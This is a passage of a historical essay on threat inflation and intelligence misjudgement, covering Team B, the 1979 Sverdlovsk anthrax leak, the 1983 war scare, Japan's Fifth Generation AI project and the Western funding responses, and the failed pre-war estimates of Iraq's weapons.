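The passage omits an obvious explanation for the missing system, which is that the research had not worked. By the probability rule given earlier, failing to find something should never increase belief that it exists, but Team B came close to counting the failure as evidence that the system existed.

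But it said only that this "could be" the implication, and it asked for a neutral scientific review because the US Navy was withholding much of the evidence. It insisted that the chance of Soviet success was "not zero", though the agencies had not put it at zero either. The suspicion had some basis, since the Soviet navy did fit some submarines with wake sensors during the Cold War. No public evidence has emerged that these or any other devices let the Soviets keep track of American missile submarines.

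### Planning for a nuclear war and wanting one

Pipes never accepted that Team B had been wrong. He said in 2003 that its task had been to find out whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy, and that the evidence since the Soviet collapse had proved "totally, completely" that it did. The historian Derek Leebaert agrees that Team B was right on the key issues, though he grants that it made mistakes. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) praises the report for exposing mirror-imaging, which it says still distorts American assessments of adversaries.

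They have a strong case on military doctrine. In 2005 the Polish government published a map from a 1979 Warsaw Pact exercise in which Soviet-led forces fired nuclear weapons at Western Europe and advanced to the Rhine within days. Soviet officers planned to fight through a nuclear war, not just threaten one. In the exercise, however, NATO used nuclear weapons first. Garthoff notes that Soviet planning, like Western planning, always assumed the other side would start the war.

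The political scientist Richard Betts thinks much of the dispute came from confusing how a state plans to fight if war comes with what it hopes to achieve politically. Soviet doctrine for fighting a war was plainly offensive, and hardly anyone in 1976 denied it. But there were many signs that Soviet leaders would do almost anything to avoid nuclear war. In Betts's view, the two countries looked different to Pipes because he compared Soviet war plans with American political aims. American commanders also had detailed plans for using nuclear weapons.

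If Betts is right, Pipes can be correct about doctrine and Team B can still be wrong to infer from it that Moscow was bent on "global Soviet hegemony". Anne Cahn, who worked at the US arms control agency soon afterwards, reviewed Team B's claims about particular weapons and called all of them wrong. Garthoff concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the estimates were mistaken and that the errors always overstated the danger. His conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 1977 review, which upheld several complaints about the agencies' methods. Team B found a real fault in the estimates but made large claims of its own with little to support them.

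### The programme the doubters missed

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons, and became one of the treaty's three official custodians. The convention had no inspection system. At about the same time, the Soviet government began a large secret expansion of its germ weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products, ran much of the programme. By the 1980s Biopreparat and the military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

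An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Later that year émigrés in West Germany published reports of a germ accident, some with death tolls in the thousands, and in March 1980 the US government publicly asked Moscow for an explanation. American intelligence suspected that anthrax spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals.

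Several respected Western scientists found the Soviet account believable. The most prominent was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for years against chemical and biological weapons and whom the CIA had consulted about the outbreak. He discussed it with Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986. Two years later he helped bring Soviet doctors to the United States, where they presented their data and autopsy photographs to scientists. Meselson judged the tainted-meat explanation plausible and consistent with what doctors knew of anthrax.

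He had reasons. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and people do catch it from meat. People kept falling ill for about six weeks, whereas specialists expected anyone who breathed in a cloud of spores to sicken within days. The autopsies showed damage to the intestines, as expected from bad meat. Washington had also lost some credibility. In 1981 it had accused the Soviets and their allies of spraying a poison known as "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, but Meselson and his colleagues had produced good evidence that the yellow spots were bee droppings.

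But almost everything he knew about the victims had come from the government under suspicion. That government would have sent doctors to blame meat whether it was hiding a weapons accident or had really had an outbreak of food poisoning, so their presentation was weak evidence for either explanation. The KGB had taken the hospital records. Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes that no foreigner knew about.

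American officials were right about the accident but had little idea how big the programme was. They learned its scale in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, but Soviet officials kept denying everything, even while Western inspectors toured some of the sites in 1991.

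In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, contradicted the denials by telling a newspaper that military work had caused the outbreak. He was in a position to know, having been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time. In June Meselson took a team there. His colleague Jeanne Guillemin interviewed the victims' families, and the team worked out where each victim had been during the day on Monday 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran south from the military compound through the city. Farther along the same line, animals had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day.

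Contaminated meat would have killed people where it was sold and eaten, and could hardly have killed them along a straight line downwind of a laboratory. Meselson and his colleagues concluded in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, that the spores had come from the compound. In the people who fell ill late, the spores had lain dormant in the lungs for weeks. The pathologists' hidden samples showed bleeding in the chest, typical of inhaled anthrax, in every case they examined. The infection had also damaged the intestines, but it had spread there through the blood.

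Meselson had been wrong for more than a decade, but he then did more than almost anyone to prove the Soviet story false. His critics think he was too trusting and that his reputation gave the story undeserved credibility. The complaint is fair, because he wanted the convention to survive and a proven violation would have damaged it. But the people who had suspected a violation needed the evidence he collected to settle the matter.

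### The Soviet image of America

The Soviet scientists in the secret programme had their own threat narrative. President Nixon had ended American work on offensive germ weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, who rose to be deputy head of Biopreparat, recalls in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought this was a lie and believed they were catching up with a hidden American programme. They were running their own programme behind a civilian front and assumed the Americans were doing the same. In December 1991 Alibek toured the former American sites with a Soviet delegation and found abandoned or converted buildings. He changed his mind, and the following year he emigrated to the United States. By his account, military members of the delegation still wanted to report that the American programme existed.

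Soviet leaders also feared a surprise nuclear attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced RYaN, a worldwide intelligence effort to detect American preparations for one. The name comes from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Much of what is known about RYaN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. East German files confirm that it existed.

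Moscow sent its officers lists of warning signs, such as lights burning late in government offices. The London station was to report any rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid. Gordievsky says that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them, and their reports then seemed to confirm Moscow's fears.

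The year 1983 was tense. In March President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and proposed a missile shield. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In November NATO held an exercise, Able Archer 83, in which its headquarters rehearsed procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

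How close this came to disaster is still disputed. In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and that talk of war was largely propaganda. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had proposed Team B when it had different members, reviewed the episode and criticised the agencies for playing down Soviet fear. It wrote that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on "a hair trigger".

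The historian Simon Miles rejects this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He argues that RYaN was much less developed in 1983 than is popularly believed, and that Soviet intelligence followed Able Archer closely enough to know it was an exercise. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then among the most senior officers on the Soviet General Staff, later told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that he did not remember the exercise. No Politburo record yet published shows the leadership expecting an attack that week.

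The evidence that Soviet leaders had a lasting fear of surprise attack is much stronger than the evidence that they panicked in November 1983. Leaders who remember the German invasion of 1941 may spend years watching for another attack without expecting it on a particular day. The lasting fear alone counts against Team B, which had described the Russian outlook as "confident and aggressive rather than anxious and defensive" and expected the Soviet threat to peak between 1980 and 1983.

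On 18 November 1983, a week after the Able Archer exercise ended, a surprised Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets seemed so afraid of being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended it. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech on relations with Moscow, though his staff had begun work on it before the exercise and an election was coming.

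## 1981–1993: Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

In 1983, while relations with Moscow were at their most tense, many members of Congress were also worried about Japan, an American ally. The Japanese government had begun a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. The United States, Britain and the European Community each responded with their own research programmes, most of which cost more than Japan's. This is the earliest large case in which fear of a rival's AI programme shaped policy.

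### What Japan announced

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented the Fifth Generation project at a conference in October 1981. According to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, the project was to run alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. Its name implied a break with the four earlier generations of computers, which engineers distinguished by their components, from vacuum tubes to dense microchips.

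Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relays an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers. Japanese computers had roughly caught up with Western ones, and MITI wanted the country to start making original contributions. More than 100 committee meetings between 1979 and 1981 produced a plan for a thousand-processor prototype that would make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second. American officials said existing machines of this kind made about 10,000 a second. In 1982 MITI and the computer companies set up a research institute, ICOT, to do the work.

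An ordinary program is a list of instructions for the computer to carry out. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose the facts are that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's, and the rule is that a grandparent is a parent's parent. To find Carol's grandparent, the computer uses the rule to break the question into two simpler ones. It looks for Carol's parent and finds Bob, then looks for Bob's parent and finds Ann. Each use of a rule is one logical inference.

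The planners hoped this would also work for the knowledge of a doctor or a translator. If people could write such knowledge as thousands of rules, a fast enough machine might answer questions that nobody had prepared it for. The number of possible chains of reasoning grows very quickly as people add rules, so the planners wanted many processors that could follow different chains at once. But however fast the machine was, someone still had to write the rules, including all the ordinary facts that people never think to state.

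### The alarm in America

The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They expected the Japanese project to achieve much of what it promised, and warned that the United States would fall behind in computing unless it organised a similar effort. *The fifth generation*, a magazine article under their names (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), opened with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu's teaching that knowledge is power. It added that officers of the Imperial Japanese Navy had memorised his treatise in the Second World War.

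Feigenbaum told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that he suggested the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, as one of the bodies that could respond. DARPA had long funded his research, and two companies he had helped to found won contracts under the programme that followed.

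His warning fitted a stock image of Japan as a country that followed a single national plan, adopted Western inventions and then outdid the inventors. Some writers see today's picture of China in AI as a continuation of older Western images of Asia. The image of Japan had some basis. In about a decade, Japanese firms had passed American ones in memory chips and taken much of the market for cars and televisions. Creative Computing (1984) called Japan "our most potent challenger". In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the danger. "Look what they have done to us in the automotive industry," he told its director, Robert Cooper.

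Japan's success in markets such as cars was a poor guide to its prospects in AI, though. Japanese firms had won those markets by making known products better and more cheaply, whereas ICOT was trying to make something nobody knew how to build. American companies also had a far larger share of the world computer market. The 1981 conference was good evidence of what MITI wanted, but little evidence of whether Japanese engineers could deliver it.

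### The responses

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had been seeking a large increase in research money. He took the idea to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as MITI was announcing its project. In his written proposal of September 1982, he used Japan as the main argument for the spending. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field" and warned that Japan planned to spend five times as much on it as the United States.

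The Japanese government spent about 8 billion yen on the Fifth Generation in its first three years, or roughly $33 million at the exchange rates of the time. DARPA asked Congress for $50 million for the first year of its own programme alone. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for what became the Strategic Computing Initiative, promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". The programme was to produce a robotic land vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983.

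American industry had already begun to organise. Early in 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, called a meeting of 18 industry leaders in Florida. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium whose members shared the cost of research and the right to use the results. It opened in September 1983 with 19 companies. In 1984 Congress reduced the damages such ventures could face under antitrust law.

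Japan invited Britain to take part in the Fifth Generation project, and a British delegation attended the 1981 conference. The British government instead funded research at home through the Alvey Programme, named after John Alvey, the telecommunications engineer who chaired the committee that proposed it. The European Community set up ESPRIT, which paid companies and universities in different countries to work together.

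| Programme | Years | Approximate cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–93 | ¥54 billion ($417 million) | Government |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–93 | $1 billion | Defense Department |
| MCC, United States | From 1983 | $300 million in eight years | Member companies |
| Alvey, Britain | 1984–90 | £350 million | Government and industry |
| ESPRIT, first phase, European Community | 1984–88 | 1.5 billion ECU | Half Community, half industry |

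The dollar figure for Japan comes from *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The ECU was the Community's unit of account, a forerunner of the euro. Together the four responses cost several times as much as the Japanese project, but the comparison overstates the spending caused by fear of Japan's AI. Much of the money went to microchips and software engineering, and European officials had been discussing joint research with the big electronics firms before MITI's conference.

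### What visitors to Japan could see

The CIA had needed spy planes to look for Soviet missiles, but anyone interested could visit the Fifth Generation project. ICOT welcomed foreign scientists and held open conferences in English. Cooper and Kahn both went to Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind the United States and taking the wrong approach.

Cooper kept using the threat anyway. He later told Roland and Shiman, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," and admitted that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material to support it.

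This was a different kind of failure from the missile gap. The Air Force officers of 1960 may well have believed their own forecasts, but Cooper repeated a claim he thought was weak. He did believe in the research, and Japan was the argument that worked best in Congress. When Kahn redrafted the proposal in May 1983, he replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the outside threat but kept the research he wanted to fund much the same. Stubbornness hardly explains why members of Congress believed in the Japanese threat, since an official well placed to correct them was encouraging that belief.

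Many American computer scientists also thought Feigenbaum was raising a false alarm. In 1983 ICOT had only about 40 researchers, all under 35 and on loan from their companies for three years. None of them was working on common-sense reasoning, although the project's more ambitious goals depended on it. A national drive to capture AI would probably have been bigger, but MITI planned to expand the project, so the small staff was only moderate evidence against the alarm. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told Creative Computing in 1984 that he had held "a very skeptical opinion of AI for a long time", though he had never thought it impossible.

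The sharpest criticism came in a December 1984 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Two board members, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted that AI was as ready for use as DARPA claimed. Brooks had led the software work on IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, and Everett had helped to develop the computers for America's air defences. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that could not yet be solved. He suggested that the military would do better with powerful versions of the small computers that commercial competition was already improving.

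Brooks and Everett's argument about the American programme applied equally to Japan. If nobody knew how to build a reasoning machine within ten years, MITI was not going to build one either. Their dissent appeared deep inside a mostly favourable report, a year after Congress had approved the money.

### How the projects ended

ICOT began with Prolog, a logic programming language designed to follow one line of reasoning at a time, which made it unsuitable for a machine with a thousand processors. Kazunori Ueda, a researcher on the project, designed a new language that let many processors work at once by committing to one rule at each choice, without going back to try the others. Programmers therefore had to code much of the searching that Prolog had done automatically.

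By 1992 ICOT had built workstations, several parallel machines, an operating system, and trial programs for theorem proving, legal reasoning and genetic data analysis. Furukawa's figures imply that each processor in the parallel machines could make about 200,000 inferences a second. A thousand of them working together perfectly would have reached the lower part of the planners' 1981 target range. The hardware therefore came reasonably close to its target, but its speed did not produce anything like general intelligence.

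In June 1992 the *New York Times* described the project as "fizzling to a close", in a report that Watkins reprinted in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The project had missed many of its goals, and Japan's computer industry did not want the technology. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Fuchi recalled that critics had once called the project reckless, and said they now complained "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

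ICOT built its machines in small numbers and for one style of programming. Companies that sold ordinary microprocessors by the million could afford to keep redesigning them, and by the early 1990s general-purpose computers, which Brooks had favored, were so fast and cheap that few customers had any reason to buy a specialized one. Much of ICOT's software would run properly only on its machines, which almost nobody else had. A two-year follow-on project that began in April 1993 adapted the software for standard computers.

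Foreign specialists judged the project more favorably than the newspapers did. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. But many of the evaluators worked in the same field and wanted the project to continue. Shapiro (1992), whose own programming language had influenced Ueda's, called the final evaluation workshop "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials who attended. Speaker after speaker praised the project and urged them to extend it.

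Japan's planning was less unified than its image suggested. MITI had to bargain with the Ministry of Finance over the project's budget every year, and the manufacturers that lent engineers to the project had commercial plans of their own. Jervis had suggested that governments see their rivals as more united than they are, and Congress seems to have seen Japan this way.

Strategic Computing didn't achieve machine intelligence either. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought expert systems showed little promise and moved support towards parallel computers. The programme ended on 30 June 1993, and according to Roland and Shiman hardly anyone noticed.

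### Was the money wasted?

One verdict is that Western governments spent heavily against a threat that never came. Japan did not take over AI, and Cooper, who ran DARPA when it launched Strategic Computing, had not expected it to. The opposite verdict is that the scare led governments to fund useful research. Roland and Shiman, whose history DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, say Strategic Computing helped persuade a sceptical industry that computers with very many processors had a future, but they are less impressed by its record in AI.

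Both verdicts are partly right, but the second defends the research, not the alarm. Parallel computers would have been just as useful if nobody had mentioned Japan. Congress might also have paid for them without the scare, since Kahn wanted the money anyway and Reagan was raising the defence budget sharply. The scare did make the programme easier to sell, but the sales pitch had a drawback. Cooper insisted on promising specific military machines by specific dates, and Kahn warned that nobody could schedule discoveries that way.

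The alarm about Japanese AI seems to have been mostly dropped rather than corrected. The *New York Times* did conclude in 1992 that even MITI could misjudge the future of technology. By then Washington's worry about Japan had shifted to memory chips, where the Japanese lead was real, and the US government was helping to fund Sematech, a consortium of American chip makers.

The argument for computing research had also changed. In January 1990 the agencies that wanted a successor to Strategic Computing agreed to present it as something the country needed for its own sake. They avoided talk of competitiveness because George H. W. Bush's White House disliked anything that sounded like industrial policy. The successor programme received funding without anyone having to explain why Japan had not won.

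## 1991–2005: Iraq's missing weapons

Unlike the alarm about Japanese computers, which faded without an official inquiry, the alarm about Iraq's weapons led to a war and was then investigated. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. American teams then searched the country and found no stockpiles and no nuclear programme, and investigators read the secret files of the US intelligence agencies. The WMD Commission (2005), which President George W. Bush had set up to explain the error, told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD).

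### Why suspicion was reasonable

Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and American analysts had already underestimated its nuclear programme once. In November 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they judged that it probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had seen no organised programme. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait early in 1991, UN inspectors found that Iraqi scientists had been working on several ways of enriching uranium. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq quotes the intelligence agencies' later admission that the country "had been much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected".

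Analysts had also estimated that Iraq held up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. Iraq declared none to the UN in 1991. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, defected in 1995. Iraqi officials then admitted they had made about 30,000 litres and loaded some of it into bombs and missile warheads.

In 1998 Saddam stopped cooperating and the inspectors left. American analysts expected him to exploit their absence, though by the end of 2000 they had no firm evidence that he was rebuilding the nuclear programme. During 2002 they worried about being surprised again, as they had been in 1991. Albert Wohlstetter had accused officials of overcorrecting for the missile gap by underestimating Soviet missiles. Analysts seem to have overcorrected the other way on Iraq, overestimating its weapons programmes after underestimating them before 1991.

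In September 2002, while Congress was debating an attack on Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on its weapons. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate report, the intelligence agencies had never produced an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons. They finished this one in about three weeks. The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002) state that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". The agencies had high confidence in that claim and moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They also admitted that they lacked specific information on many important points.

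### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement rested mainly on high-strength aluminium tubes, which Iraq had been trying to buy in large numbers since early 2001. The CIA believed the tubes were for the rotors of gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it. The Energy Department, where most of the government's nuclear experts worked, thought they were more likely to be bodies for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

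The tubes were made of the same alloy as those in the Iraqi rocket and had exactly the same dimensions. Iraq had declared this use of the alloy to inspectors in 1996, and the Energy Department had circulated the dimensions in August 2001. But the Army's centre for foreign weapons told the CIA that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. According to the WMD Commission, the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

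In the estimate, the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau both dissented on the tubes. State's analysts noted that the Iraqis had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret, and they did not find the case for a revived nuclear programme compelling. The Energy Department still accepted that Iraq was reviving its programme, based on other evidence. This included a report that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger, which State called "highly dubious". The documents behind that report were crude forgeries, one of which gave the wrong day of the week for a meeting.

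The estimate attributed its conclusion to "most agencies", but those agencies did not agree on the reasons for it. The CIA said it would not have reached the conclusion without the tubes, while the Energy Department reached it despite rejecting the tubes as evidence. One of the department's analysts later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq had no revived programme.

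After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its centrifuge work in 1991 and that the tubes were for rockets. The CIA had thought the manufacturing tolerances were too strict for a rocket. The Survey Group learned that engineers had tightened the tolerances because they hoped to make the rockets more accurate and feared being blamed for bad parts. These reasons did not fully explain the strict tolerances, since Iraq was also accepting cruder tubes of its own for the same rockets.

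### Curveball's laboratories

An Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany supplied most of the evidence for Iraqi biological weapons. American intelligence called him Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service passed on almost 100 of his reports, which described truck-mounted laboratories that hid the production of germ weapons from inspectors. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him. The Pentagon's service did not try to check his story because it saw its role as passing on reports and thought checking them was the analysts' job.

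Several people had doubts about Curveball before the war. An American who met him in May 2000 reported that he seemed to have a terrible hangover. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of a fabricator, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he said the trucks took in and out of one site. Analysts dismissed this evidence, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites.

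In the autumn of 2002 a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the service handling Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative described Curveball as crazy and said he might be inventing things. At a heated meeting on 19 December, one of the division chief's subordinates argued that nobody should rely on Curveball. The CIA's main analyst on the subject replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate, and she won the argument. The division chief says he warned the agency's two top officials, George Tenet and John McLaughlin, shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Both men denied being warned. The WMD Commission was confident that some doubts had reached McLaughlin, but found no sign that anyone passed them to Powell.

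The estimate attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to several sources. One was an exile whom the Pentagon's intelligence service had declared a fabricator in May 2002. But the service had not withdrawn his report, and analysts began using it again two months later.

After the war, investigators found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret work began there. He said he had seen an accident kill 12 workers at one of the sites in 1998, but travel records showed that he was abroad at the time. The CIA was first able to question him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. Two trailers that American troops had found, which the CIA had called probable germ laboratories, were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

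### Chemical stocks and tanker trucks

Earlier in 2002 the agencies had put Iraq's chemical stockpile at between 10 and 100 tonnes. In October they raised the estimate to between 100 and 500 tonnes and said Iraq had added much of the stockpile in the past year. The lower figure came largely from gaps in Iraq's accounts of what it had made and destroyed. Analysts inferred the recent growth from satellite photographs of ammunition depots, which showed a type of tanker truck that had accompanied Iraqi chemical weapons in the 1980s.

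Analysts inferred that the trucks were there because of chemical weapons. They inferred from the number of trucks that Iraq had already issued these weapons to its forces. They then concluded that Iraq must have started making them again, and the agencies stated this conclusion with high confidence. If each inference is 80% likely to be right, given that the previous one is right, the chance that all three are right is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

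American analysts had acknowledged in general terms that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's stockpile. The trucks they saw at suspect sites could also have been carrying water or firefighting equipment. Analysts started to notice more trucks in March 2002, when American satellites began to photograph the sites much more often, so the apparent increase in activity may have been a result of the extra photographs. Some analysts did not know that satellite coverage had increased.

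Chemical and biological analysts also reinforced each other's beliefs. One senior chemical analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that Iraq had little left. They changed their minds after Curveball's reports because they reasoned that a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991. The only chemical weapons the group found were leftovers from before the 1991 war.

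### The inspectors return

UN inspectors went back to Iraq in November 2002 under Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, and carried out more than 700 inspections before leaving in March 2003. They found some empty chemical warheads. They also found missiles that flew farther than the UN allowed, as American intelligence had reported, but no stockpiles or mobile laboratories. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council on 7 March that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

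Blix was suspicious of the Iraqis and complained that they had not fully accepted disarmament. But when he told the Security Council in February that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agents were missing from Iraq's accounts, he added that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". By contrast, Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, had said in January that the lack of new finds "could be evidence, in and of itself, of Iraq's noncooperation". The CIA had already reasoned in the same way about the inspections of the 1990s, telling a senior policymaker in a memorandum that years of "fruitless searches" indicated that the mobile laboratories were well hidden.

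By Bayes' rule, a failed search should lower belief in a weapon more when the weapon is hard to hide. Trucks can move, and a country the size of Iraq has many places to store a few hundred tonnes of chemicals, so failing to find these was fairly weak evidence that they did not exist. A uranium enrichment programme needs factories and imported machinery, so ElBaradei's report deserved much more weight. The inspectors had also searched places that American intelligence had identified. The Nation's opinion article *Bush Threw Us a 'Curveball'* argues that Powell's speech was aimed squarely at rebutting the inspectors.

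Before the war, several Iraqi sources said that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and intelligence officers tended to dismiss this as disinformation. When Iraq said the aluminium tubes were for rockets, the CIA called it a cover story. The WMD Commission said that analysts had ended up with a theory nothing could disprove, because they counted both supporting and contrary facts in its favour.

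### Why Saddam would not clear himself

Saddam had destroyed his weapons but behaved as if he still had them. The Iraq Survey Group, which could question his captured officials, concluded that he had conflicting aims. He got rid of the weapons because he needed the UN to lift the economic sanctions that were ruining Iraq. But he also wanted Iran and other enemies to believe that he still had them, and he thought that full inspections would expose his weakness. He believed that chemical weapons had repelled Iranian attacks in the 1980s and had helped keep American troops out of Baghdad in 1991.

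Saddam Hussein first tried to hide the weapons. When the inspections of 1991 proved more thorough than he had expected, he ordered Kamil to destroy large quantities without keeping proper records. Iraq could not later prove the destruction, and perhaps only half a dozen senior officials knew about it. In December 2002 Saddam surprised his generals by telling them that Iraq had no such weapons. Some still expected him to bring out chemical weapons if the other defences failed.

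Khrushchev had boasted of missiles he did not have, whereas Saddam officially denied having the weapons but obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this. The Survey Group also judged that he meant to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended, so American analysts were closer to the truth about his intentions than about his capabilities. Much of this account comes from prisoners, who had reasons to blame Saddam and to please their questioners, but it fits what the searchers found.

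American analysts had treated Iraqi obstruction as strong evidence of hidden weapons. It was strong evidence only if a disarmed Iraq would have been unlikely to obstruct, and nobody had asked why a disarmed Iraq might. According to the WMD Commission, the agencies produced no paper in 12 years on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. The senior intelligence officer for the region said it would have been very hard to get such an idea published, even as an exercise.

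### Four explanations

The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had examined Team B in 1978, published its report on Iraq in July 2004. It blamed "groupthink", meaning a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, which led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and play down contrary evidence. It also criticised "layering", or building new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward, as analysts had done with the trucks.

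The WMD Commission, also known as the Robb–Silberman Commission, gave a similar account the following year. It considered analysts' initial suspicion of Iraq reasonable, but criticised them for coming to require proof that Iraq had no weapons and for failing to tell policymakers how little evidence they had. It found no case in which political pressure had changed a judgement.

Robert Jervis, who had studied misperception since the 1960s, thought these reports were too confident that better methods would have produced the right answer. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), he argued that the most plausible inference was that Iraq had weapons, and that the analysts' main fault was excessive confidence. If they had done their work well, they would have reached the same conclusion but held it less firmly. He also objected to the word "groupthink". Psychologists had coined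 it for small groups whose members suppress their doubts to avoid conflict, whereas the agencies had argued over the tubes for more than a year.

Jervis is persuasive about the weapons programmes as a whole, since even the commission thought the agencies would probably have reached the same conclusion if they had paid attention to Saddam's political position. Jervis is less persuasive about the tubes, because anyone who compared them in 2002 with the rocket Iraq already had could have seen that they matched. Without the tubes, the CIA by its own account would not have judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

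The remaining explanation is that officials deceived the public. Time's *No Holds Barred* noted that the commission had not addressed whether senior officials exaggerated the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that nobody could judge the commission's proposals without knowing how hard the White House had pushed the agencies. Analysts' denials of pressure are weak evidence, because few people would admit to bending their conclusions. Some analysts did tell the commission that the approaching war had led them to assume the worst, since American troops might soon face the weapons.

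The public version of the intelligence estimate on Iraq sounded more certain than the classified one. The classified text begins, "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), omits "We judge that". The agencies published it three days after the classified text, and the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the passages they left out. The Senate report's chapter on the *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* describes the two sets of judgements as almost identical in substance. But the omission mattered, because the missing words told readers that the statement was an inference.

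Some officials went further than the agencies. In August 2002, before anyone had asked for the estimate, Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. In 2008 the Senate committee reported, over the objections of most of its Republican members, that the intelligence had supported many official statements about the weapons but officials had left out the doubts. It also found that the intelligence contradicted claims that Saddam was prepared to give such weapons to terrorists.

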